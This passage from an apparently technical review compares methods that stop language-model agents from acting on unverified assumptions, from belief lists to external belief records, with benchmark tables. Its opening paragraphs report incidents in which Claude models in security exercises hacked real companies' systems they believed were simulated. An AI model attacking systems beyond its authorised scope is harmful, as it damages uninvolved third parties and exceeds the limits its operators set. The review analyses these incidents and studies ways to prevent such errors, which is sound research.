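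The evidence was not trivial to weigh, because security exercises often include realistic details. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the network is simulated, as its instructions say, then sees something 20 times as likely on a real network as in a simulation. The probability that the network is real rises from 1% to about 17%. A simulation is still more likely, but a 17% chance of attacking a stranger's computer is ample reason to stop and ask.

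The cases do not support a comparison between models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three were isolated incidents, not a controlled experiment. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have.

The search for further cases relied partly on models too. Anthropic's first search, which was automated and covered about 141,000 records, missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

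## Trials of prompts and checks that make the agent verify before acting

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to reduce false assumptions through the prompt alone, by having the model keep a written list of its beliefs. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, they put three agents in a five-room bomb-defusal game like the one in the study by Gama and colleagues. The agents knew the map but had to inspect each bomb to learn the order in which to use their coloured wire cutters.

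In the plain version, an agent received an observation, then chose an action and a message to its teammates. Its prompt contained the rules and the last two rounds. In the belief version, the agent updated a short text of key facts before choosing, and this text stayed in its history. For example, the text might list a bomb's colour sequence as unknown until an agent inspected the bomb.

GPT-4 teams defused every bomb with or without the belief list, but the list cut the average number of rounds they needed from 28.3 to 12.3. It also cut invalid actions from 28.2% of the total to 13.9%. Each condition had only three trials. The list added text, which the model updated every round.

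The 50.7% figure is weak evidence about unverified assumptions. Invalid actions were those the rules did not allow, such as moving to a room that was not adjacent or using a cutter the agent did not have. The prompt already stated which rooms were adjacent and which cutters the agent had, so most of these errors were failures to use known information. Li and colleagues also saw agents make an unverified assumption by stating a bomb's sequence without having inspected it, but such a statement does not make an action invalid. The agents' answers to questions about their own knowledge are better evidence that their beliefs improved. Human annotators judged 80.0% of these answers correct without the list and 97.2% with it.

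The prompt included only two rounds of history, so the list also served as the agent's memory. A model that can keep its whole history may gain less from the list.

### Restating the situation before each action

Later work suggests that writing down the current state is not enough. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) changes one instruction in the ReAct loop. Instead of having the model think about its current condition and plan its future actions, it tells the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before acting. For example, a ReAct agent that has found a spray bottle would write that it should take the bottle next, while a ReflAct agent would write that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle it needs to put on the toilet.

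The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and Jericho (a set of text adventure games).

| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct | Jericho, ReAct | Jericho, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 93.3 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 66.4 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 15 | 20 |
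| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 60.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 | 0 | 10 |

ReflAct helped most in ALFWorld with the smallest model. The Jericho test had 20 games, so GPT-4o's improvement there amounts to three games. In a further test with Llama-3.1-8B, an agent that stated only its current state or only its goal did worse than ReAct, so the benefit came from relating the two.

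ReflAct can correct a false belief that the agent's own history contradicts. In one ScienceWorld task, a ReAct agent saw a cup of lead on a table, wrote a thought that assumed it already had the lead, and left for the foundry without picking it up. When the researchers replaced that thought with a statement of the agent's situation and goal, the agent completed the task.

Kim and colleagues also measured the share of actions that produced an error such as "Nothing happens". Averaged over the four models, this share was lower with ReflAct, and the models wrote slightly more text per step. The measure does not separate errors caused by unverified assumptions from those caused by forgotten facts.

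ReflAct gives the agent no new observations and does not stop the model from guessing. The worked example in its ALFWorld prompt begins by listing likely places for a spray bottle. That is a sensible way to order a search, but guessing in the same way could lead an agent to write that the hallway is probably next to the bedroom.

Written claims strongly influence the next action. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a ReAct thought before acting, the average entropy of its action probabilities fell from 1.23 to 0.30, meaning it was much more committed to one choice. In one worked example, inserting a false thought made the wrong actions more likely. A model that writes down an invented door may therefore rely on it more than if it had written nothing.

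### When the model audits its own text

The main objection to checks without new evidence is that the model may approve its own invention. *Verify Before You Commit*, by Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), tries to prevent this with a more demanding audit, called SAVER, which has four steps:

1. The model writes several chains of reasoning in different styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence.
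2. A selection program picks two that differ in structure.
3. An auditor looks in each chain for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and circular reasoning. For each fault, it names the step and states what would count as a repair.
4. The model changes only the faulty steps, and the auditor checks the result. This repeats for up to ten rounds before the agent commits to an answer.

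The researchers tested SAVER with small models on question answering and fact checking, where a false assumption leads to a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one article.

| Method | Faults per chain | Chains with no fault | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 1.98 | 24.9% | 38.3% |
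| SAVER without the audit | 1.37 | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVER without the repair | 1.56 | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| Full SAVER | 0.37 | 81.4% | 43.7% |

Unlike most trials of remedies, this one counted unsupported claims directly, and the number fell sharply. But the trial used the same audit to guide the repairs and to count the claims, so any invented fact the audit missed would survive the repair and be left out of the count. The audit and repair made almost no difference to the number of correct answers. The improvement in accuracy over ordinary reasoning probably came from writing several chains of reasoning and choosing among them.

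The audit is more convincing when it can compare a claim with a source. In one example, the model guessed that an arena had about 3,700 seats. The auditor flagged the number as unsupported, and the repair replaced it with the figure from a retrieved document. But if the record doesn't mention a door, an auditor can flag the claim that one exists without being able to find out whether it is true. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits take more computation than a single answer and may be unnecessary for simple tasks.

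A simpler form of self-review, called Self-Refine, made agents worse. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini criticise and revise each proposed action without gathering new information. Its success rate fell by 3.6 percentage points on AppWorld's ordinary tasks, 1.9 on the harder ones and 8.2 in ALFWorld. In the logs, the reviews often introduced false assumptions about the environment and confidently rejected actions because of them.

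### Actions taken only to find something out

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, make looking a separate stage of planning. Their method, InfoSeeker, repeats a cycle:

1. The model plans actions that test its understanding of the environment. In the first round, the prompt tells it not to try to achieve the goal yet.
2. The agent carries out these actions.
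3. The model summarises what the results revealed.
4. Using the summary, the model plans the task itself, and the agent carries out that plan.
5. If the plan fails, the model designs small tests to find out why.

The researchers built five simulated tasks, each with a normal version and at least one altered version that hides a fact or breaks an expectation. In one altered version, a robot arm's controller adds a constant error to every movement. In another, the "left" command moves a robot right. The table shows the percentage of altered tasks solved within 100 actions, including those spent looking, compared with the best of four other planning methods on each task.

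| Alteration | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with a constant error | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot with reversed controls | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint tubes with wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Paint container already dirty | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Hidden inventory, one stack of blocks | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
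| Hidden inventory, several stacks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The hidden inventory task is the most like an unseen door, because the agent has to rearrange blocks without knowing whether its inventory already holds one, and it can find out by checking. InfoSeeker did much better with a single stack but worse with several. According to Fang and Ke, its most common failure in the block tasks was a misleading or irrelevant summary in step 3. An agent can therefore observe correctly and still plan from a false belief, because the plan is based on the model's summary of what it saw.

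Warning the model that it might be wrong had less effect than making it check its environment. Other methods given a general warning about possible misunderstandings and insufficient exploration solved at most 28% of the single-stack problems, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. The conservative prompt in Coin Collector worked much better than this warning, but it also suggested a nearer subgoal.

The extra looking did not slow the agent down overall. With one minute per attempt, InfoSeeker solved 98% of the single-stack problems, while the next-best method solved 62%. That method had solved at most 4% under the limit of 100 actions, so the size of InfoSeeker's advantage depends heavily on whether time or actions are limited. The experiments measured success but did not count false assumptions.

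### Grounding an action in the environment

InfoSeeker looks before the model has settled on a plan, so it may examine things that turn out not to matter. ACCORD, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose for the failures they found in AppWorld, waits until the agent proposes a specific change, such as placing an order. It then works as follows:

1. The software holds the action back and passes it to a second agent, together with the task and the history.
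2. The second agent picks out relevant facts from the history.
3. If something is missing, it makes read-only calls, which return information without changing anything.
4. It approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent receives the evidence or instructions on what to read, and tries again.

Step 2 can catch a fact that the agent has forgotten or misread, and step 3 can catch a false assumption about something it has never seen. For the unread film note, the second agent could open the note and compare it with the message before the message went out. The main agent is also instructed to inspect raw content instead of guessing its structure.

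The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, ReAct | Ordinary tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, ReAct | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

Much of this improvement came from the instructions to the main agent. With GPT-5-mini, the instructions alone raised success on the harder tasks to 60.4%, and the second agent added 2.2 percentage points. On the ordinary tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the second agent added 6.0. An instruction to survey the applications at the start did not help by itself, and success on the ordinary tasks fell slightly, to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues explain that an early survey cannot target a later action, and that its results may be many steps back by the time the agent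 needs them.

By the tenth change in an ordinary task, agents with ACCORD had made an average of 40.2 read calls, compared with 24.3 without it. The second agent's calls to the model require further computation. The results cover only completed tasks and reads, so they do not show how many of the extra successes came from correcting a false assumption.

In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a report before each action but does not approve or reject anything. The report covers the main agent's location, what it is carrying, the objects it has seen and the places it has not visited. The second agent must leave out anything the main agent only inferred, and it may not use common sense, such as the expectation that apples are in the fridge. If no observation settles a fact, it must write "unknown". These rules address the weakness of the 2023 belief list, which did not distinguish guesses from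 observations. However, a language model still writes the report and may break the rules. Success rose by 7.4 percentage points with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B.

### Trying to refute an action

A check can gather real evidence and still look in the wrong place. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and reads the guest list, and both support its plan. It does not look for the message in which one guest cancelled. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, use this example to argue that an agent should search for evidence against its action. Their method, BlackSwan, has three stages:

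1. **Expect.** The model states what the proposed action should achieve.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that could turn out false, before making any new observation. For the dinner bill, one might be that a guest on the list did not come.
3. **Test.** It tries to settle each doubt by rereading the history or making read-only calls. It then marks the doubt as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, where deferred means that no available evidence can settle it.

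One confirmed doubt is enough to block an action, but deferred doubts do not block it. When an action is blocked, the model writes a replacement. After three replacements, the last version runs even if a doubt about it remains, so the check reduces errors but cannot prevent all of them.

The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed with Qwen3.5-27B, with the model's extended thinking on or off.

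| Method | Ordinary, thinking on | Ordinary, thinking off | Harder, thinking on | Harder, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACCORD | 79.4 | 76.2 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 88.3 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 81.5 |

The ACCORD figures come from a reconstruction of the method, because its code was not public. BlackSwan also scored higher than the 69.8% that ACCORD's own researchers reported for the harder tasks. In WebShop, BlackSwan raised success from 38.1% to 50.8%. In ALFWorld, the plain agent already solved 98.8% of the tasks, so BlackSwan's 99.5% is little evidence of how well the method deals with hidden objects.

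Another experiment varied the question the model asked and whether it wrote its list before testing. These are the percentages of harder tasks completed with thinking off.

| Question | List written first | No separate list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for errors helped only when the model listed possible errors before checking any of them. A model that lists and checks them at the same time may choose ones that are easy to dismiss. With a fixed list, it has to judge every one.

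BlackSwan also obtained more new information than ACCORD did. In tasks that the agent failed, each BlackSwan check included an average of 0.91 reads that the agent had not already made, compared with 0.26 for ACCORD. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of the checking reads reached the application where the error was, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's. The two methods also treat doubt differently. ACCORD instructs the second agent to approve an action when it cannot determine whether the action is correct, and that agent rejected 8.4% of actions, compared with 54.4% for BlackSwan.

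Some of the improvement may come from a fixed rule in the software. If the model tries to call a function whose documentation it has not read, the software replaces the call with a request for the documentation. This would catch a guessed field name such as "card_id" whether or not the model flags the guess.

With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many of the harder tasks as ReAct, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. With the fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, the success rate rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. Oh and colleagues say that the model may keep raising the same doubt when an instruction has several reasonable meanings, and they suggest that it should then ask the user.

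In the final results, BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, and made 39% fewer changes with wrong values. These error counts are more informative than success rates, but a wrong value can come from bad arithmetic or a misread record as well as from an unverified assumption.

### One door under three methods

The differences matter more when the agent does not know where a door leads. Suppose the agent in the five-room house is in the living room with the slippers. It can see that the bedroom and the guest room are next door. It assumes that the bedroom leads to the hallway, when in fact the guest room does.

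**Acting and observing.** The agent goes to the bedroom, where the new observation lists only the living room as a neighbour. This is evidence against its assumption, so it can turn back and try the guest room. The mistake adds two moves. Alternating between acting and observing reveals the false assumption only after the agent has acted on part of it, and only if the model uses the new observation.

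An agent trying to get from the living room to the hallway can first write a list of its beliefs. It might write that the living room adjoins the bedroom and the guest room, and that the hallway's position is unknown. This makes clear that any route would be a guess, but doesn't show which room to try. If the agent instead writes that the bedroom leads to the hallway, a later check that only rereads the list will accept that guess as fact. The list is more useful once the agent has visited the bedroom and recorded that there is no way through, because that entry can stop it from going back.

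In the ALFWorld version of BlackSwan, a refutation check can identify a false assumption without stopping the agent from acting on it. For example, the agent predicts that moving to the bedroom will bring it closer to the hallway, but flags that this may be wrong. The agent's history doesn't show whether the bedroom leads to the hallway. During the test stage, the agent can look around, check what it is carrying or examine something nearby, but it is not allowed to walk to another room. Looking around the living room reveals nothing new, so the model defers the doubt and the agent goes to the bedroom anyway.

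The outcome changes if evidence is already available:

| Available evidence | Acting and observing | Written belief list | Refutation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None within reach | Catches the error in the bedroom | Can only mark the door as unseen | Raises the doubt, then defers it |
| The agent saw the bedroom's exits earlier | Catches it before moving only if the model recalls them | Catches it if the entry is correct | Can catch it by rereading |
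| An unread floor plan hangs in the living room | Catches it before moving only if the agent happens to read the plan | Cannot catch it without another observation | Can catch it by reading the plan |

This works only if the model identifies the right assumptions as uncertain. If it is so confident about how houses are laid out that it treats its assumption about the bedroom door as certain, the test stage will not check that assumption.

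An InfoSeeker agent could inspect the bedroom before planning, but in this house it has to walk there to see the exits, so it would take the same two extra moves. Looking first saves moves only when the agent can learn about the door from somewhere closer.

If the bedroom door locks behind the agent, an agent using the plain loop discovers its mistake too late. The refutation check would not stop the agent either, because a deferred doubt does not block an action. Under the rule for when to look, proceeding despite a deferred doubt is suitable only for moves that the agent can easily reverse.

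## Trials of maps and belief records kept outside the model

When a language model writes its own list of beliefs, it can record a guess as if it were an observation. Several systems guard against this by having an ordinary program keep the list. The model may still suggest facts, but the program stores them, removes those that an observation rules out, and passes the updated list to the model or a solver.

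### Formal descriptions that grow with each observation

In *PDDLEGO*, the language model uses each observation to propose lines to add, replace or delete in a PDDL problem file, and a program applies these edits to the previous version. No separate step checks the model's edits against the observation, so its proposed lines in effect enter the file as facts, and a wrong line stays until a later edit replaces it.

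With GPT-4 Turbo in Coin Collector, this method solved 78% of the problems, compared with 58% when the model rewrote the whole file each time. Leaving old lines unchanged evidently prevented many errors. Yet the same model solved 94% when it chose actions directly. The editing method often failed at loops, where a new door led back to a room already in the file.

When the editing method succeeded, it took 7.8 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for direct action, and made 0.2 invalid moves instead of 3.3. These averages leave out failed runs, so they overstate the method's advantage if it failed mostly on the longer problems. The method also needed a domain file and a list of nearer subgoals, both written by hand, and it ran about five times more slowly.

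In PDDLego+, the later system by Gong and colleagues, the model writes both files, so the system does not need a hand-written domain file. The model extends the files after observations and repairs them after errors. It can therefore misdescribe what an action does as well as how the rooms connect.

*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) gives the model less control. The domain file is fixed, and a program writes a new problem file before every action. A small fine-tuned model translates each observation into candidate facts. The program accepts a fact only if its terms fit the domain file and it refers to known objects or placeholders. If the task requires an object that the agent has not found, the program adds a placeholder and a list of places where the object could be. Checking a likely place carries a smaller penalty in the solver's calculation than checking an unlikely one. If the agent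 checks a place and doesn't find the object, the program excludes that place from every later file.

Song and Hoehndorf removed these parts one at a time on seven text games. Without the exclusions, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.64, and the agent repeated 12 checks per run. Without the ranking of likely places, the score stayed at 1.00 and steps rose from 31 to 38. Discarding refuted guesses mattered more here than ranking the remaining ones well. This fits the result from the Coin Collector program that guessed badly but still found every coin.

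### Updating a probability after an unreliable observation

These systems treat each observation as certain. When an observation may be wrong, the record needs probabilities. Suppose the door between the bedroom and the hallway is open with probability 0.7. The agent's camera correctly reports an open door 80% of the time and a closed door 90% of the time. Between observations, an open door swings shut with probability 0.1, and a closed door stays closed. The camera now reports "closed".

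1. **Predict.** The probability that the door is still open is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the probability that it is closed is 0.37.
2. **Weigh the report.** An open door and a report of "closed" have a joint probability of 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.126. For a closed door and the same report, it is 0.37 × 0.9 = 0.333.
3. **Rescale.** The new probability that the door is open is 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.333), or about 0.27.

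Skipping the first step would give 0.34. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm skipped it, an omission that makes the result wrong whenever the state can change.

Their engine performs this calculation for every possible state. At each step, it gives the language model the resulting probabilities but not the log of past actions and observations. The model proposes no facts. Someone has to specify in advance which states are possible, how actions change them and how reliable the observations are.

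Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that rereading the raw history is no substitute for a belief state kept outside the model. They accept that the history contains all the information in the belief state, which is calculated from it, but object that a language model responds to the wording and order of the text. Suppose the door cannot move, and the camera reports "closed" and then "open" in one run, but "open" and then "closed" in another. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.81 both times, so an ideal agent would act the same way. A language model receives two different texts and may act differently. It also has to recalculate the probability at every step, which they say it does unreliably.

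They prove that an agent whose model is given only the belief always responds to the same belief with the same action probabilities. The proof does not show that the agent's actions are good, since an agent that always opens the left-hand door would also meet this condition. It also does not show that a model cannot update beliefs correctly from text, which has to be tested by experiment.

In the main experiment, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. All three agents used GPT-4o and played 40 games.

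| Agent | Successful games | Listening actions | Average return | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 | 0.00 | −12.00 | 459 |
| Belief written in words | 32 | 0.00 | −12.00 | 249 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 | 1.45 | 3.06 | 1,270 |

The first two agents opened a door after hearing a single sound. Doing so loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). A second sound that agrees with the first raises the probability of choosing the right door from 0.85 to 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7 points.

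The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. In a separate run, the same version of the engine succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84%, with an average return of −9.23. On a larger task, a simulated network of six machines with 64 possible states, the differences in return were too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also does not test the argument about history, because neither of the other agents received any history. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to add a ReAct agent that rereads its log and a version of the engine with recent history in the prompt, but their budget did not cover either.

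### A belief record that the agent can query

Kumar and colleagues let the agent decide when to consult the record. As in their experiment with uneven object locations, an ALFWorld agent can ask where an object might be, and the program rules out places the agent has searched. The agent can also ask what it has seen in a container or whether it has searched a place. The program uses fixed rules to extract the facts from the game's messages. In the main tests, it took each object's possible locations from the game's placement rules and at first treated them as equally likely.

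The BabyAI version also includes a map. The program is built for a room of 6 by 6 cells and can place the room on its map once the agent has seen two adjacent walls. The map shows a question mark in each cell that may still contain an unseen object, a dot in each cell ruled out, and a letter for each object the agent has seen. The tasks involve no hidden doors.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding the belief record together with a program that rejects impossible actions helped every model. Sonnet already solved most of the ALFWorld tasks and mainly saved a few steps there, but it improved substantially in BabyAI. For the two smaller models, the belief record also worked better than a plain memory of what the agent had seen. The queries did not count as steps, although each one requires another call to the model.

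Part of the benefit came from the game's rules about where objects can be placed. In one task, the agent had to find an egg, which the game had put in the garbage can. A Sonnet agent without the belief record searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of actions. The agent with the record received a list that left out the places where the game never puts eggs, and it found the egg. Giving both agents the placement rules as text would show how much of the benefit comes from tracking beliefs and how much from knowing the rules.

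### Planning for more than one hidden layout

Keeping two possible layouts can change an agent's first move. Suppose the agent is in the living room with the slippers. The guest room is next door, and the bedroom is two moves away, through the dining room. The hallway opens off the bedroom with probability 0.6 and off the guest room with probability 0.4. The agent sees a room's exits when it enters. The table shows how many moves it needs to reach the hallway.

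| Room tried first | Hallway off the bedroom | Hallway off the guest room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Guest room | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |

The guest room is the better first choice whenever its probability is above one third. A planner that weighs both layouts goes there first, but one that keeps only the more likely layout goes to the dining room.

In *Dynamic Planning with a LLM*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023) tested an agent called LLM-DP in ALFWorld. The agent keeps observed facts separate from the possible locations of unseen objects. The language model fills in the unknown locations to produce three complete worlds. A solver finds a plan for each, and the agent follows the shortest. A program then uses the new observation to update the observed facts and rule out locations.

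In this example, choosing the shortest plan would send the agent to the guest room, but this rule ignores probability. If the guest room had a probability of only 0.1 and still appeared in one of the three worlds, the agent would go there first and need 4.7 moves on average instead of 3.3.

With GPT-3.5, LLM-DP solved 96% of the tasks, compared with 54% for ReAct. When Dagan and colleagues replaced the model's guesses about locations with random ones, the success rate was still 96%, so the improvement did not depend on the model's common sense about where objects are. Random guesses reduced token use from 633,000 to 67,000 but lengthened the average successful run from 13.2 to 15.0 actions.

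Tru-POMDP, the household planner by Tang and colleagues, does weight its possible worlds. The language model proposes which objects are relevant, where they should go and where hidden ones may be. It gives confidence scores to the sets of objects and to the possible locations of hidden objects, and a program multiplies these scores to weight each complete world. After every action, the program removes the worlds that do not match what the robot sees.

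If the total remaining weight falls below 0.3, the program prompts the model for new worlds. If 0.2 remains, for example, Tru-POMDP leaves the surviving worlds at 0.2 and gives the new ones 0.8, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would scale the surviving worlds back up to 1. This allows for the possibility that the first list missed the true world, but it can take weight away from the correct answer if the list was complete. Tang and colleagues report that in five simulated kitchens, Tru-POMDP succeeded more often and used fewer tokens than planners that relied on a language model alone or combined one with a simpler search.

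### Rules that an experiment can overturn

An agent that knows where a door is may still be wrong about what opens it. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) keep a record of such rules across many episodes. They tested it in MiniGrid, using two rooms separated by a locked red door, with three keys. The red key never works. The blue key opens the door in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, and the agent is not told about the change.

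The method works as follows:

1. The language model predicts what each possible action will do, for example that the red key will unlock the red door.
2. When a prediction fails, or when an unknown fact would affect the next decision, a program uses the recorded changes to form a rule that the agent can test, such as "the blue key unlocks the door".
3. The agent tests the rule. The event that first suggested it does not count as sufficient evidence.
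4. The program lets the rule guide plans once it has held in at least two episodes and with at least two different sets of objects. At least one of these successes must be independent of any decision that the rule influenced.
5. If a later result contradicts the rule, the program narrows it, suspends it or, after repeated failures, retires it.

The task had three versions. In the "box" version, the agent can lift the target box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the "door" version, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it as a separate action with empty hands. The third version was a milder control. The table shows the percentage of episodes solved with Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after the working key changed. The fixed agent used the same model but learned no rules, and WorldEvolver is a rival system that learns from stored transitions.

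| Agent | Box, before | Box, after | Door, before | Door, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| WorldEvolver | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| EvoBelief | 61.7 | 95.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.3 |

The first two versions contradict a model's likely assumptions, so the fixed agent was bound to do badly. The control is a fairer comparison, and EvoBelief's success rate there was still about 30 percentage points higher. EvoBelief used its early episodes largely for experiments, which probably explains why success in the box version was higher after the change than before it. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiments, success fell to the level of an agent without learned rules.

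The result did not depend on the particular colours. When every colour and room name was exchanged for another, EvoBelief solved 80.8% of episodes in the box and door versions, and the fixed agent solved 7.1%. EvoBelief made about 8.5 model calls per decision in MiniGrid, and its experiments used actions that could have gone toward the task.

### Keeping hypotheses apart from admitted facts

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) stores what the agent suspects separately from what it knows. Before the task begins, the language model reads old records and proposes facts and general rules. A program accepts only those that fit a fixed vocabulary, cite their source and pass further tests.

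During the task, the model proposes hypotheses, each with conditions that the agent can observe. The program marks a hypothesis as refuted if any reading contradicts it, as confirmed if every condition holds, and otherwise as open. It treats a missing reading as unknown, not false. The agent can make a repair that depends on a hypothesis only after the hypothesis is confirmed, but it may look around at any time. In the five-room house, this would let the agent walk to the bedroom to see its exits without recording the hallway connection as a fact.

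Lee and colleagues tested OntoAct on simulated factories, each with one hidden fault, using GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off. On the largest factories, OntoAct repaired 90% of the faults and made 1.6 unsuccessful repairs per task. The next-best method, which wrote its rules in ordinary language, repaired 65% and made 17.8 unsuccessful repairs per task. They also designed the benchmark, and some of its tasks reward combining facts from several records, which OntoAct is built to do.

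A strict checker can also stop an agent from acting. NeSyC, another system that checks actions against learned formal rules, repaired nothing in any of the factories. Lee and colleagues inspected its low-scoring runs in a survival game and found that the system had learned conditions so restrictive that it could not plan and kept waiting.

### How an external record can still be wrong

Updating a probability correctly does not fix a bad starting estimate. Suppose a language model gives the bedroom door a 0.99 probability of being open instead of 0.7, and the door cannot move. After the camera reports "closed", Bayes' rule gives 0.96 instead of 0.34. It would take four "closed" reports in a row, with independent errors, to bring the probability below 0.5. Tru-POMDP's weights come from the model's own confidence scores, so it can inherit this overconfidence.

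The list of possibilities may also omit the true one. In the ALFWorld record by Kumar and colleagues, the probabilities of the listed places always add up to 1, leaving none for "somewhere else". If five places are listed and the object is in none of them, the program gives the last one a probability of 1 after four unsuccessful searches. In 4 of 36 tasks on medium-sized factories, OntoAct's model never proposed the true fault as a candidate. The Belief-State Engine at least flags any observation that its model of the environment treats as impossible, which can alert a person that the model is wrong.

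MemPlan can create the same gap by excluding the right place, and its exclusions are permanent. Song and Hoehndorf warn that an ambiguous or misread message could cause this error. They suggest lowering a candidate's priority instead of removing it when the evidence is weak.

Hand-written state variables may not work in other buildings. The BabyAI map assumes a room of a fixed size, and its program treats an unchanged view as a failed step. In a long, featureless corridor, a successful step could leave the view unchanged, and the program would record the agent as one cell behind its true position. This is the same kind of error as the stale locations in the formalizers' PDDL files, although here no language model wrote the record.

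Records go out of date when something other than the agent changes the world. LLM-DP assumes this never happens. Suppose the agent finds a drawer empty, and at each later step there is a 2% chance that someone puts the missing object in it. After ten steps, the probability that the object is there is about 18%, but a record that marks the drawer as searched still gives it 0. The prediction step in Bayesian updating can account for such changes if someone has estimated the 2% chance.

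### Costs and fair comparisons

Song and Hoehndorf compared several of these systems on 134 ALFWorld tasks. They included PDDLego+ twice, once with its own detailed error messages and once with the game's ordinary ones.

| Method | Tasks solved | Steps | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 10.92 | 2.74 million |
| PDDLego+, detailed errors | 94.8% | 14.32 | 2.31 million |
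| PDDLego+, ordinary errors | 92.5% | 15.47 | 1.82 million |
| LLM-DP | 96.0% | 13.16 | 0.63 million |
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.91 | 0.91 million |

A strong model with no external record solved all but two of the tasks, so there was little room to improve the success rate. MemPlan's advantage was that it used fewer steps and tokens. Its token count leaves out the training of its translation model on 26,600 examples. The LLM-DP row matches the figures Dagan and colleagues published in 2023, so it probably does not come from a new run with a newer model.

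Some of the benefit may also come from the hand-written rules these systems receive. When Song and Hoehndorf added a description of ALFWorld's rules to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's success rate rose from 21% to 86% without any external record.

Results from different studies are not comparable even when they use the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues also ran 134 ALFWorld tasks, and their ReAct agent solved only 46.3% with GPT-5.4. In Song and Hoehndorf's study, the older GPT-5.1 solved 98.5%. One difference is that Wang and colleagues stopped runs after 50 decisions, while Song and Hoehndorf allowed 150 steps. EvoBelief's 76.1% in Wang and colleagues' setup therefore does not show that it is worse than MemPlan.

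The size of EvoBelief's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. With GPT-5.4, its success rate on ALFWorld tasks was 14.2 percentage points higher than WorldEvolver's. When every agent could also retrieve examples from its earlier episodes, the difference shrank to 4.5 points.
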